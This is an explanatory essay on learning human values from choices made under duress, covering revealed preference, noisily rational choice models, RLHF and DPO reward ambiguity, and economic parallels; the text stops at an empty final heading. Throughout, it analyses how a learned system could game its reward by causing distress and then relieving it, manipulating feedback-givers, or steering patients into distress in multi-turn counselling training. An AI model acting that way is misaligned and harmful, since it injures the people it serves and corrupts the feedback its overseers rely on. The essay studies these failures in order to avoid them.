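# Learning Human Values from Choices Made Under Duress: Limits and Alternatives

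## What is a revealed preference, and what counts as a choice under duress?

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from data, instead of writing the system's goal by hand. Much of that data consists of choices, some of which people make in awful circumstances. For example, a woman with a kidney stone might be alone at home with an AI system that manages her care. She begs it for a painkiller, refuses food and company, and would hand over her savings to get the drug. The system accurately records a very strong preference for relief, because at that moment she wants relief more than anything else on offer. If the system then looks for other occasions to satisfy preferences that strong, it will find them wherever people are in agony, and if there are too few, it could create more by causing agony.

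A human carer would not reason this way, because any carer knows that the woman would rather not have had a kidney stone. The system has only her choices and an assumption about how choices relate to values. Designers accept that limitation because writing the goal by hand looks worse. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out kidnapping people for experiments, and nobody can list every such exception in advance. So the machine has to learn what people care about, and their behavior is the obvious source of evidence.

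### What an observer can learn from a choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version of the idea, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), option X is at least as good as option Y for a person if the person chose X from a set of options that also contained Y. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone on these grounds.

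When inferring a person's preferences, the options they had matter as much as the choice they made. Classical theory, as Rubinstein and Salant describe it in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), assumes that a researcher observes both. Suppose a man hands his wallet to a robber with a gun. His options were to lose the wallet or be shot, and he preferred to lose the wallet. The day before, when he could simply keep it, he did. Together, the two choices show that he ranks keeping the wallet first, handing it over second, and being shot last. This ranking is rational and easy to model. But an observer who misses the gun will think the man could have kept his wallet, and will wrongly conclude that he preferred to give it away.

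In the kidney stone case, the observer can identify the woman's options correctly (drug now, or no drug) and still learn nothing about how she ranks a day without pain, since she never had that option. Rubinstein and Salant give an example of the same problem from game theory. Two players do best if both play a, less well if both play b, and worst if they fail to match. Each prefers the a-outcome to the b-outcome, but no choice in the game can reveal this preference, because neither player can switch between those outcomes alone.

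Most economists still tend to treat a preference as something in a person's head, for which choices are evidence, despite Samuelson's more radical hope of doing without mental states entirely. Value learning has to treat preferences this way too, because there must be some fact about a person that a system acting for their benefit could get wrong. Rubinstein and Salant give the extreme example of a person who, through a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always picks whatever makes them least happy. The choices are consistent, so an observer can easily fit a preference to them, but serving that preference for the person's good would be absurd.

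A machine needs numbers to work with preferences. A reward function, or utility function, gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The numbers represent a ranking, not amounts of pleasure. On stronger assumptions, they also represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, much as a thermometer does for temperatures. The zero point is usually a convention.

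### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and the system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the system starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best thing to do. Soares treats it as one way to build a machine that does what its operator means. However, it needs behaviour to learn from, and people can't demonstrate everything they want, such as how a robot with many joints should move.

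Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this by asking people to judge behaviour instead of performing it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. The team fitted a neural network to these choices to predict reward while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, and the contractors then compared new clips of the agent. About an hour of one person's feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which the team saw no obvious way to write a reward function by hand.

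Language models are trained in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect comparisons between its answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Lambert also notes that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, which matters for choices made under duress. Both answers may be wrong, and the reward model will still learn from the pair. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of anything.

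### The noisily rational choice rule

Both methods need a choice model, meaning an assumed link between what people value and what they do. People slip, hesitate and click the wrong button, so the link can't be "people always take the best option". The most common assumption, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational" after a formula in physics:

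P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The probability of choosing an option rises steeply with its utility. With two options, A and B, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B))).

β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and the chance of an error approaches zero as β goes to infinity. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit and relief to continued pain by 9. With β at 1, she chooses tea 73% of the time and relief about 99.99% of the time. With β at 0.1, she chooses them 52% and 71% of the time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual comparison model for RLHF sets β to 1. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) confirms that standard methods still hold it fixed, regardless of who is choosing or what state they are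 in.

A learner runs the formula backwards. If someone asks for relief on 99 occasions out of 100, the learner solves for the gap in utility that would produce such a record, and with β at 1 the answer is about 4.6. With β at 0.5 it is 9.2. The choices alone can't settle which is right, since only the product of β and the gap affects the odds; the survey notes that a researcher needs some reward function known in advance to calibrate β. This is how the system in the opening case comes by its "very strong preference". People in severe pain ask for relief with great consistency, and under this rule consistency turns into a large number. (Whether people in pain choose in anything like the way the rule supposes is another matter.)

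Under this rule, the probability of each choice depends only on differences in utility. Adding a million to the utilities of both relief and continued pain leaves every probability the same. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero because comparisons left the overall level undetermined. That level hardly matters for a robot learning a backflip, but for the woman with the kidney stone, it is how bad it is to be in pain at all.

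### Duress, coercion, manipulation and engineered distress

Duress is pressure from a threat, pain or urgent need that leaves a person with only bad options. It can arise without anyone intending it, for example from the pain of a kidney stone.

Coercion requires another party. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Allen Wood's definition, on which coercing people means reducing their acceptable options to one. Philosophers disagree about what counts as acceptable, but the definition is useful because it reflects the fact that the victim's judgement still works. A robber, for example, relies on the victim to see that losing a wallet is better than losing a life, and would find it harder to rob someone too confused to see this.

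Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues find no consensus on whether a definition requires an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness or harm. They think covertness is probably necessary, which gives a workable test. Influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if they know about it but don't accept it. It is manipulation if they don't know about it, and so can neither agree nor resist.

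Engineered distress is distress that someone causes and could have avoided causing. It can be open, as with a torturer, or hidden, as with an app that makes its users anxious so that it can sell them reassurance. The learning system itself may also cause it.

For a machine that learns from choices, the source of the pressure matters most. When the pressure comes from misfortune, the choice is reliable evidence of how the person ranks the options available at the time. The woman does prefer the drug to the pain, and a system that dismissed her pleas as unreliable data would be harmful. Similarly, a man who borrows at a ruinous rate to pay for surgery has shown that he prefers the loan to going without the operation. But if a lender's recommendation engine infers that he likes expensive loans and offers him more of them once he is well, it is wrongly treating his ranking of bad options as a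 ranking of all options.

A threat from another person corrupts the evidence in a different way, because that person set the options to produce the choice. When a robbery victim hands over a wallet, the transfer reflects the robber's wishes at least as much as the victim's. A system that took the transfer at face value and made the next one easier would help the robber. It would also make threats more profitable, whereas misreading a choice made in pain from a kidney stone wouldn't make kidney stones more common.

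When the learning system itself causes the duress, every plea for relief can be genuine and every inference from it correct. But the system helped determine which choices people would face, so it can raise its score by changing the people instead of serving them. Soares noted in 2015 that a system that rates outcomes by its operator's preferences may give a high rating to manipulating the operator until those preferences are easy to fulfil. Soares adds that forbidding all influence would not solve this, since even asking a question influences the person who hears it. Carroll and colleagues make the point about RLHF, where a system may gain by controlling the person who gives the feedback. They also point out that a search engine can coerce without any threat, by hiding results from someone who depends on it. More data can teach an outside observer about misfortune, but it does not protect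 against this problem, because a system that arranges distress only collects more of what it arranged.

### Gabriel's objections

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, grants that revealed preference has attractions as a target for AI: the data are accessible, economists have studied the method for decades, and a system that reads preferences from behaviour can respond in real time. The first objection is technical, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that gives every outcome zero, so the learner must add assumptions about how rational people are, and those assumptions are controversial. Choices also give reliable information only about situations people meet, which leaves a system ignorant of rare ones such as emergencies.

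Gabriel's deeper complaint is that nobody has explained why revealed preferences should carry authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or extreme impatience. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how other people should live. And preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than a luckier person, and so may ask for less than they deserve.

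These objections come close to the problem of duress but don't quite address it. Sen's deprived person wants too little, while a person in acute pain wants one thing intensely, so a system that corrected for adaptation by treating all preferences as stronger than they appear would misread the person in pain even more. Gabriel worries that data about emergencies will be scarce, but that holds only as long as the system has no way to cause them. The list of troublesome preferences also omits those of a sensible, well-informed person whose options someone else has deliberately made worse.

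### Preference data in 2026

AI training still uses preferences despite all this. RLHF is now part of a longer process that includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but in the November 2026 edition of his book Lambert still calls preference data the engine of the part that shapes a model to people's liking. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models, describes a stage that finds the pivotal decisions in finished research runs and pairs a chosen continuation with a rejected one. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that most systems in use at scale still rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values, even though circumstances can force people to act against what they value.

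Much of this data has little to do with anyone's suffering. Some of the pairs in *Thomson* teach a model to use its search tool before answering. AI models now supply an unknown share of the judgements, and a contractor comparing clips of a simulated robot is under little or no pressure. But Lambert also describes how applications collect preferences from their own users during everyday use, through side-by-side answers and thumbs-up buttons, sometimes for training and sometimes only for evaluation. Some of those users are ill, frightened or broke when they press the button, and a thumbs-up alone doesn't record that.

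## Why might a system that learns from choices favour suffering followed by relief?

Suppose the system in the kidney stone case looks after the woman for two steps of time, a morning and an afternoon. While she is at ease, ordinary help such as a lift to the shops is worth 1 per step to her, and a step in which the system does nothing is worth 0. A step in untreated pain is worth −10. A step with the stone and the drug is worth −1, because the drug works well but she would still rather be healthy. (These are made-up numbers. Relief removes most of the pain without making the whole episode worth having.)

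Helping her twice is then worth 2. Causing pain in the morning and relieving it in the afternoon is worth −10 − 1 = −11, and leaving her in pain all day is worth −20, so anyone who knew these values would help her twice.

The system doesn't know these values. It has a record of her choices, and under the noisily rational rule it can infer from that record only the gaps in value between the options she had each time. At ease, she chose between help and nothing, and the system correctly infers a gap of 1. In pain, she chose between relief and more pain, and it correctly infers a gap of −1 − (−10) = 9.

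To score a plan, though, the system has to add up steps from different situations, so it must decide what value each gap starts from. The simplest choice is to count "nothing done" as zero in every situation. Help at ease then scores 1 and relief from pain scores 9. Two steps of help at ease score 2, while pain followed by relief scores 0 + 9 = 9, so the system chooses the plan that includes pain.

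"Nothing done" means an uneventful morning for a healthy woman and a morning of agony for a woman with a kidney stone. Choosing where to put the zero of a utility function is usually harmless, as it is with a thermometer. Here, though, the designer has set a separate zero for each situation, so a day of agony and a day of good health both score 0 if the system does nothing. Worse pain even makes the plan score higher. If untreated pain were worth −100 and relief still brought it up to −1, the plan would score 99, although its true value would be −101.

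### The situation constant

The missing number is the situation constant, c, which is how good or bad it is to be in a situation at all. In the example, c covers both steps in pain, so its true value is −20, or −10 per step. Pain followed by relief then correctly scores 9 + c = −11.

Her choices in pain fit any value of c, because c raises or lowers the values of relief and continued pain by the same amount. From a million pleas for the drug, the system could estimate the difference of 9 between them precisely, but it still couldn't estimate c.

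The system errs whenever c is above −7, because 9 + c is then more than 2. It can therefore rate pain as bad and still get the answer wrong. With c at −6, it would rate a day of untreated pain well below a day of being left alone, but would still cause the pain for the sake of the relief.

To learn c, the system needs her to choose between situations. It could ask her, while she is well, whether she would prefer two steps of ordinary help or a morning of pain with relief in the afternoon. She would refuse the second plan. A reliable refusal would show that 9 + c is less than 2, which is enough for the system to choose correctly. To find the value of c, the system could add something else she values to the second plan and increase the amount until she accepted. She would accept at 13 units, since 2 − (−11) = 13. The system could then solve 9 + c + 13 = 2 to find that c is −20.

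People make choices like this without being asked to. Someone who drinks three litres of water a day after a first kidney stone accepts a small inconvenience while comfortable in order to avoid pain later. Such precautions are evidence about c if the person has a fair idea of how bad the pain would be, but they don't appear in a record of what people do once they are in pain.

### Armstrong's heroin model

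In *Heroin model*, Armstrong (2016) reached a similar result with a formal model of an AI that can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then does one of five things, from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. The AI aims to satisfy the person's utility function, which it has to infer and treats as a fixed historical fact.

It considers 25 candidates. Five are simple: the person likes heroin a lot, likes it a little, is indifferent, dislikes it a little or dislikes it a lot. The other 20 are compound, meaning the person's taste depends on whether the AI forced the drug on them. One of these describes a person who strongly wants heroin if forced to take it and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise.

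Armstrong gives the AI sensible starting beliefs: a 45% chance that the person strongly dislikes heroin, a 45% chance that they mildly dislike it, and a 10% chance of everything else. In the model, forcing heroin on someone who strongly dislikes it is worth −2 and leaving them alone is worth 2, while for mild dislike the values are −1 and 1. Together, these two possibilities contribute −1.35 to the expected utility of forcing heroin and 1.35 to that of leaving the person alone. The remaining 10% can change either total by at most 0.2, so the AI leaves the person alone.

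In a second version, the AI first learns that people desperately seek more heroin after being forced to take it, and mildly avoid it otherwise. Armstrong also has the AI assume that people are rational, so that their behaviour always matches their utility function. Of the 25 candidates, only the compound function described above fits both facts, so the AI becomes certain of it. The AI then forces heroin on the person, which has an expected utility of 2 under that function because it creates a strong preference and satisfies it. Leaving the person alone has an expected utility of 1, because it satisfies only a mild preference.

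The AI behaved well only until it could predict people accurately. Armstrong blames the assumption that people choose rationally. Forced heroin overrides what a person values, so a learner with a correct model of how people choose would draw no conclusion from the craving that follows. A learner that assumes rationality can't discover its mistake by watching people, because a complicated enough utility function can make any behaviour look rational.

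That diagnosis fits addiction, but the problem in the kidney stone case arises without any irrationality. The woman in pain wants the drug, the drug is good for her, and the choice model describes her correctly. A better model of addiction would therefore not solve the problem. Whether an induced craving should count at all is a separate question, raised by the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of someone who is deliberately addicted to a drug by another person and then kept supplied with it.

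A commenter on the post objected that the person in the model never decides whether the AI forces heroin on them, so the AI can subtract 1,000 from every outcome in the forced branch without changing any prediction about what the person will do. The behaviour fits "worth 2 if forced" and "worth −998 if forced" equally well. The AI forces heroin in the first case and leaves the person alone in the second. The commenter called this "undefined behavior", since the result depends on which function the AI's starting beliefs favour. The number subtracted, called a situation constant, could just as well be 1.5.

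Armstrong replied that comparing utility functions always requires some normalisation, meaning a rule that puts them on a common scale, and that a good rule might also work between the two branches of a compound function. Armstrong added that the higher score for heroin came from an earlier version of the idea, in which the AI estimated the size of a reward from how hard people worked for it afterwards, so desperate seeking counted as evidence of a more valuable branch. In another comment, someone asked why desperate seeking should show that having heroin is very good, when it could equally show that going without is very bad. The second reading is right in the relief example, where the gap of 9 runs from −10 to −1 but the naive learner places it from 0 to 9.

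The commenter also suggested settling the matter by looking at whether the person tries to bring the situation about. Suppose some event X always accompanies forced heroin. The person will try to prevent X if the forced branch is terrible for them, and to cause X if it is wonderful. If they do neither, the AI should treat the two branches as equally good, so it has no reason to cause X.

This sensible rule amounts to learning c from precautions, but it is weakest against dangers people don't know about. The woman takes no precautions against her own care system because she has never considered that it might give her a kidney stone. The rule would treat her inaction as indifference, and the system would set c at −7, where both plans score 2. A tie is better than a preference for pain, but the true difference between the plans is 13, and the system would choose the painful plan if it were slightly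 easier to carry out.

Given the objection, such an AI won't necessarily force heroin on people, but the evidence doesn't prevent it from doing so. The outcome depends on a number that the data don't determine, and a designer may set that number without noticing.

### Reward models and the level of a prompt

The reward models behind language models have the same gap, and their designers know about it. These models give each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The predicted choice between two answers depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to every score changes no prediction. Two reward models could therefore fit the data equally well even if one scored all replies to people in pain 1,000 points higher than the other did.

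Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent and describe the ambiguity as well known. They also show that it does no harm in the usual setting, where the system receives a prompt, answers it and stops, because equivalent reward functions lead to the same best behaviour there. The system can't choose who writes to it, so it gets an extra 1,000 points for prompts from people in pain whatever it replies. Their method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This is practical only because a term that takes a great deal of computation depends, like the extra points, on the prompt alone and cancels out.

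Other training methods also discard the constant. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling model with a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. The counselling model wrote 16 replies for each conversation, and the training method used the difference between each reply's score and the average of the 16. If the reward model overrated every reply in that conversation by 1,000, the average would also rise by 1,000 and the differences would stay the same.

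The protection fails once a reply affects the next prompt. Baldo and colleagues also trained their model on multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient, whose messages depend on the model's replies. The reward for a conversation is the average of its scores at each turn. Two conversations that start the same way can lead to different patient messages, each with its own arbitrary score level, and subtracting the group average no longer removes the difference. If the reward model gave higher scores to replies to distressed messages, whatever the reply, the counselling model would earn more reward by making patients distressed.

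There is no particular reason to expect the levels to fall that way. A neural network has to give every prompt some level, and which level it gives depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises from the differences it was trained on. It might just as well underrate distressed messages, in which case the counsellor would steer patients away from mentioning their troubles, which is also bad. (Baldo and colleagues were looking for other faults. Under the reward model alone, for instance, about 60% of the counsellor's replies came to begin with "Okay".)

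In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) encountered the same term when they tried to extend Rafailov and colleagues' method to tasks with many turns. The term, which is hard to compute, no longer cancelled because it varied with the state the conversation had reached, so they changed the training objective to make it independent of the state. This change makes the method workable, but it provides no information about which states are better for anyone.

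Such information would have to come from comparisons between situations, and ordinary preference data contain few of them. According to *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for longer conversations, the pairs in existing datasets often differ only in the final turn. Annotators then choose between two endings to the same conversation and never judge whether a different conversation would have been better. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a more general point: if people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data can't support a claim that a particular poem is better than a particular program. The same reasoning could apply to data that compare people at ease only with other people at ease, and people in pain only with other people in pain.

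One alternative is to compare whole conversations that share a starting point, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes. An annotator who reads both transcripts can see that one counsellor frightened the patient and then offered comfort, while the other never frightened them. This is close to asking the woman beforehand to choose between two whole days. But the method depends on the annotator noticing where the distress came from.

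*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much each kind of data can reveal about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. Comparisons between any two fragments of behaviour, regardless of where they begin, determine the reward for everything that can actually happen, but only if people make mistakes exactly as the noisily rational rule assumes and can compare fragments of any length. The early experiments with simulated robots were closer to this ideal than today's language models are, because the two clips in a pair generally began from different states. Comparing those clips left one overall reward level undetermined, whereas comparing answers to the same prompt leaves one undetermined for every prompt.

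Watching someone act reveals less, but for most purposes this doesn't matter, because a system that plans in the same environment usually behaves the same way under every reward function that fits. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can fail when a system learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another where actions have different effects. A care system is in this position. The woman's choices while in pain don't affect whether she gets a kidney stone in the first place, so the situation constant makes no difference in her environment. The system's own actions might affect whether she gets one, and then the constant determines which plan scores highest.

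### The same gap in economics

Economists encountered this problem decades earlier, when they tried to work out how much more money a family needs for each extra child. They express the answer as an equivalence scale. If a couple with one child needs $24,000 to live as well as a childless couple on $20,000, the larger family's value on the scale is 1.2. Governments use these scales to measure poverty and set benefits. A tempting way to estimate them is to study what families of different sizes buy.

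In 1979 Robert Pollak and Terence Wales argued that spending data can't show whether a family with two children is better off than one with three. Perry explains why in *between a rock and a hard place*, a review of equivalence scales. The data show what a family prefers to buy given the number of children it has, which is a conditional preference. An economist also needs to know how the family ranks having two children against having three, which is an unconditional preference that spending data don't reveal. If a family with two children and $12,000 to spend has a third child, Pollak and Wales wrote, how much it must then spend to be no worse off "depends on how the family feels about children".

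One survey of 55 published scales found that estimates of the extra income for a couple with one child ranged from none to 47%. Perry applied two respectable scales to New Zealand's benefits. For such a couple on unemployment benefit, one scale implied that the state overpaid by $11 a week and the other that it underpaid by $5.

Ignoring the constant causes opposite errors in the two cases. Most parents are presumably glad to have their children, so a scale that counts only the expense makes them look worse off than they are. A learner that counts only the relief from a kidney stone makes patients look better off than they are, because nobody is glad to have one.

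Economists have looked for the missing evidence in several places. *The welfare interpretation of consumer equivalence scales* points to the decision to have children: since many people choose to, the benefits must outweigh the costs for them. Like the woman's refusal, this is a choice about entering the situation, and it shows the direction of the constant but not its size. Lifetime saving and borrowing also provide some information, because couples may save before they have children. But when James Banks, Richard Blundell and Ian Preston estimated the cost of children this way in 1994, their figures were too high. According to Blacklow's *Intertemporal Equivalence Scales*, they got usable figures by adding an arbitrary amount per child to lifetime welfare.

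Bollinger, Nicoletti and Pudney (2012), in *Two can live as cheaply as one… but three's a crowd*, instead used more than 110,000 answers from a British survey that asked people how well they were managing financially. They concluded that a first child almost doubles the income a couple needs. But the question was about money, so parents who were short of money but happy would count as worse off.

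The closest match to the relief example comes from dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use for decisions that people or firms make repeatedly while taking future consequences into account. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that with A possible actions in each of X states, there are A × X payoffs to find, but choices provide only (A − 1) × X independent constraints. The researcher therefore has to supply one payoff per state. The relief example has two actions and two states, so the researcher has to supply two of the four payoffs.

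The usual solution is to pick one action in each state and fix its payoff in advance. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers often pick inaction, the status quo or staying out of the market, and set it to zero, which is exactly what the naive learner did. Another convention, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) lists, makes the payoffs in each state sum to zero. A third possibility is to fix the best action at zero. All three fit the woman's choices perfectly, but they give different plans:

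| Rule for setting the zero in each situation | Help twice | Pain, then relief | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing is 0 | 2 | 9 | Pain, then relief |
| The options average 0 | 1 | 0 | Help twice |
| The best option is 0 | 0 | −9 | Help twice |
| True values | 2 | −11 | Help twice |

The second rule gets the right answer by luck. With one more step each of relief and help, it would favour pain by 4.5 to 1.5. The third rule counts every unmet need as a loss, so it never rewards creating one. But it also rates a person who is permanently ill and well medicated as no worse off than a healthy person who gets ordinary help.

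*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes fixing one action's payoff as "a *normalization*, not a restriction". That is fair if a researcher only wants to reproduce the observed behaviour, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that fixing the payoff can mislead researchers who want to predict the effects of a change. For example, a firm may pay to enter a market and be able to sell its equipment for scrap when it leaves. If researchers set the scrap value to zero, they will underestimate the cost of entry, because otherwise they couldn't explain why firms enter. The model will still match every recorded entry and exit, but the effect it predicts for an entry subsidy can have the wrong sign.

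The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. Using land prices as outside evidence about payoffs, the researchers could reject the zero payoffs that an earlier study had assumed. The corrected and uncorrected models predicted the same response from farmers to a lasting change in crop returns, but responses in opposite directions to more expensive fertiliser. Predictions are generally reliable when a policy adds a known amount to payoffs, but generally unreliable when it changes how people move from one state to another, as a system that can cause kidney stones does.

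*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a later paper by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), takes a more modest approach. It makes weak assumptions about the missing payoffs, rather than filling them in, and calculates the range of answers that remain possible. In the relief example, if we assume only that untreated pain is no better than being left alone in good health, then c is at most 0. Pain followed by relief could still score as much as 9, so this assumption is too weak to rule that plan out. If we also assume that being in pain and relieved is no better than being left alone in good health, then untreated pain is worth at most −9 per step and the plan scores at most −9. The system should therefore help her twice, even though it has never measured c.

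That second assumption holds for kidney stones but not for many other discomforts. People go hungry before a good dinner and run marathons for the pleasure of having finished. So someone has to decide whether the assumption applies to each situation, and they can't work that out from choices made inside it.

### What the failure needs

A learner favours suffering followed by relief only if it treats the strength of a choice as a measure of how much good satisfying it does. A learner that counted every satisfied preference as 1 would score two steps of help at 2 and pain followed by relief at 1, so it would not harm someone's kidneys in order to relieve the pain. But it would also rank a lift to the shops equal to morphine, so designers want to measure strength.

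The learner favours suffering followed by relief only if it also assigns too small a penalty to entering the situation. In the example, any penalty above 7 protects her, but a penalty that works for one pain may fail for a worse one. If untreated pain is worth −100, relief scores 99, and the penalty has to exceed 97. A fixed penalty for causing distress would therefore fail first where the distress was greatest.

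Finally, the system needs some power over whether the situation arises. Without it, the naive scores can be useful. A system that has time to help only one of two people, and can't affect who is in pain, will correctly choose to relieve the woman's kidney stone pain, which scores 9, over giving the man a lift, which scores 1. But this power can be much more ordinary than the ability to poison someone. For example, a care system that reminds the woman to drink water can stop reminding her. Because "nothing done" is set to zero, the system loses no points for the lapse, and if she then develops a stone, relieving the pain scores 9.

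## Which assumptions about the chooser fail under pressure?

In the relief example, the woman chose as the noisily rational rule predicts and the learner knew her options, but it still went wrong because it lacked the situation constant. Real people under pressure often don't follow the rule either, which can lead the learner to conclude that a frightened person likes doing what they did, or to miss how badly they wanted something.

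### Leaving the gun out of the model

Suppose a robber says "your money or your life" to 100 people, and 99 hand over their wallets. With β at 1, a choice made 99 times out of 100 implies a utility gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. A learner whose model omits the gun would therefore infer that people prefer giving their money to strangers over keeping it, by more than the value of four lifts to the shops in the relief example.

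A learner that accounts for the gun does the same calculation with the options the person actually had. The gap of 4.6 is then between losing the wallet and being shot, so the learner infers only that people value their lives more than their money.

The first learner still gets people's values wrong when data from ordinary days are added. Suppose half of the recorded encounters are robberies, where 99% of people hand over the wallet, and half are ordinary meetings, where 1% do. People then hand it over half the time overall, so the learner infers that they are indifferent to keeping their wallets.

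Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated a robot that watched demonstrations in small grid worlds and inferred how bad it was to cross lava. Being wrong about the person's options often did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. The effects of assuming too many options and assuming too few cancel out on average if the two mistakes are equally common and the person would make the same choice from the real list of options as from the robot's list.

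Errors were most harmful when the learner's and the chooser's lists each contained options missing from the other, and the best option was only on the learner's list. They could do ten times as much harm as the worst cases of similar errors. The robbery is an example, because keeping the wallet in safety is only on the learner's list and being shot is only on the victim's. The victim hands over the wallet, which is really the worst option on the learner's list, so the learner wrongly concludes that the victim would rather lose the wallet than keep it safely.

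A learner can detect such a mistake if someone does something its model rules out, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe behaviour. But handing over a wallet at gunpoint wouldn't reveal the mistake, because people also give money to strangers when no one is threatening them, for instance to buskers and charities.

### Panic looks like indifference

Even with the gun in the model, 4.6 is far too small a gap between losing a wallet and being shot, and it is that small because one person in a hundred refused. That person may have frozen, misheard or thought the gun was a toy, but a learner that holds β at 1 can only explain the refusal by inferring that being shot isn't much worse than losing a wallet.

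The same thing happens with pain. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit and relief to continued pain by 9. Her β is 1 when she is calm but falls to 0.1 in agony, when after two nights without sleep she misreads labels and presses the wrong buttons. A learner can infer only β times each gap from her choices, so one that keeps β at 1 throughout infers a gap of 1 for the tea and 0.9 for the relief. If it can do only one thing for her, it will make her tea instead of relieving her pain.

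This error hides the one in the relief example. If the learner estimates that relief is worth only 0.9, causing pain in order to relieve it no longer scores higher than two steps of ordinary help. But a system that is harmless for this reason will also neglect people already in pain. Fear can also make a person more focused, which raises β and leads the learner to overrate whatever the person chose.

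If the learner's β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the error multiplies every inferred reward by the same number and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a noisily rational learner that makes any other mistake about the chooser can't be sure of ranking all plans correctly. If the person's β falls in a crisis and recovers afterwards, a learner that assumes it is constant shrinks some rewards and not others. The learner can still work out the best action in each situation, as long as the person takes that action more often than any other. But it loses the relative sizes of the rewards, which a care system needs when two people call for help at once.

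### Obedience as a goal

People do many things they dislike because they want the results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may love vegetables, or she may hate them and want to stay healthy. If she hates them, an assistant that assumes she loves them will keep cooking them when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

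Under threat, most actions are means to an end. A hostage lies on the floor when told to because he wants to live. Suppose an annotator compares two short clips, one in which the hostage lies down and one in which he stays standing, and prefers the first because the hostage would probably be killed after the second. The usual method for learning from such comparisons assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, so it attributes the value of staying alive to lying down itself.

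Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can measure expected future value instead of immediate reward. This happens when every comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states together. The learned reward for each state then equals, up to a constant, the value of everything the person expects to follow from it. Longer clips produce a mixture of immediate reward and expected future value.

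Even a slight mixture can be disastrous. In the paper's main example, an agent spends most of its time in an uneventful state worth 0. Occasionally it can enter an unpleasant state worth −1, which is the only route to a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, it returns to the uneventful state. If the goal is worth 100 and the agent waits an average of 100 steps for a chance to leave the uneventful state, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or just under 1 per step.

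Now suppose the learner assigns the unpleasant state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward. The agent can stay in that state indefinitely, so under the learned reward, staying earns 5 per step, while going on to the goal earns about 1. The agent therefore never leaves and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The trap requires a goal that the agent can't reach often and an unpleasant means that it can repeat at will. Captivity has both, because a hostage goes free once but can obey an order every minute. A system that gave obedience a small share of the value of freedom would score higher, by its own measure, if it kept issuing orders than if it freed the hostage. But the proof covers only the three-state example, and it is an open question how often real tasks have this structure.

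Inverse reinforcement learning is less prone to this error because its choice rule already scores actions by their expected consequences. But using it requires knowing what the person expected to happen, including what they thought the gunman would do.

### Evils that can't be ranked

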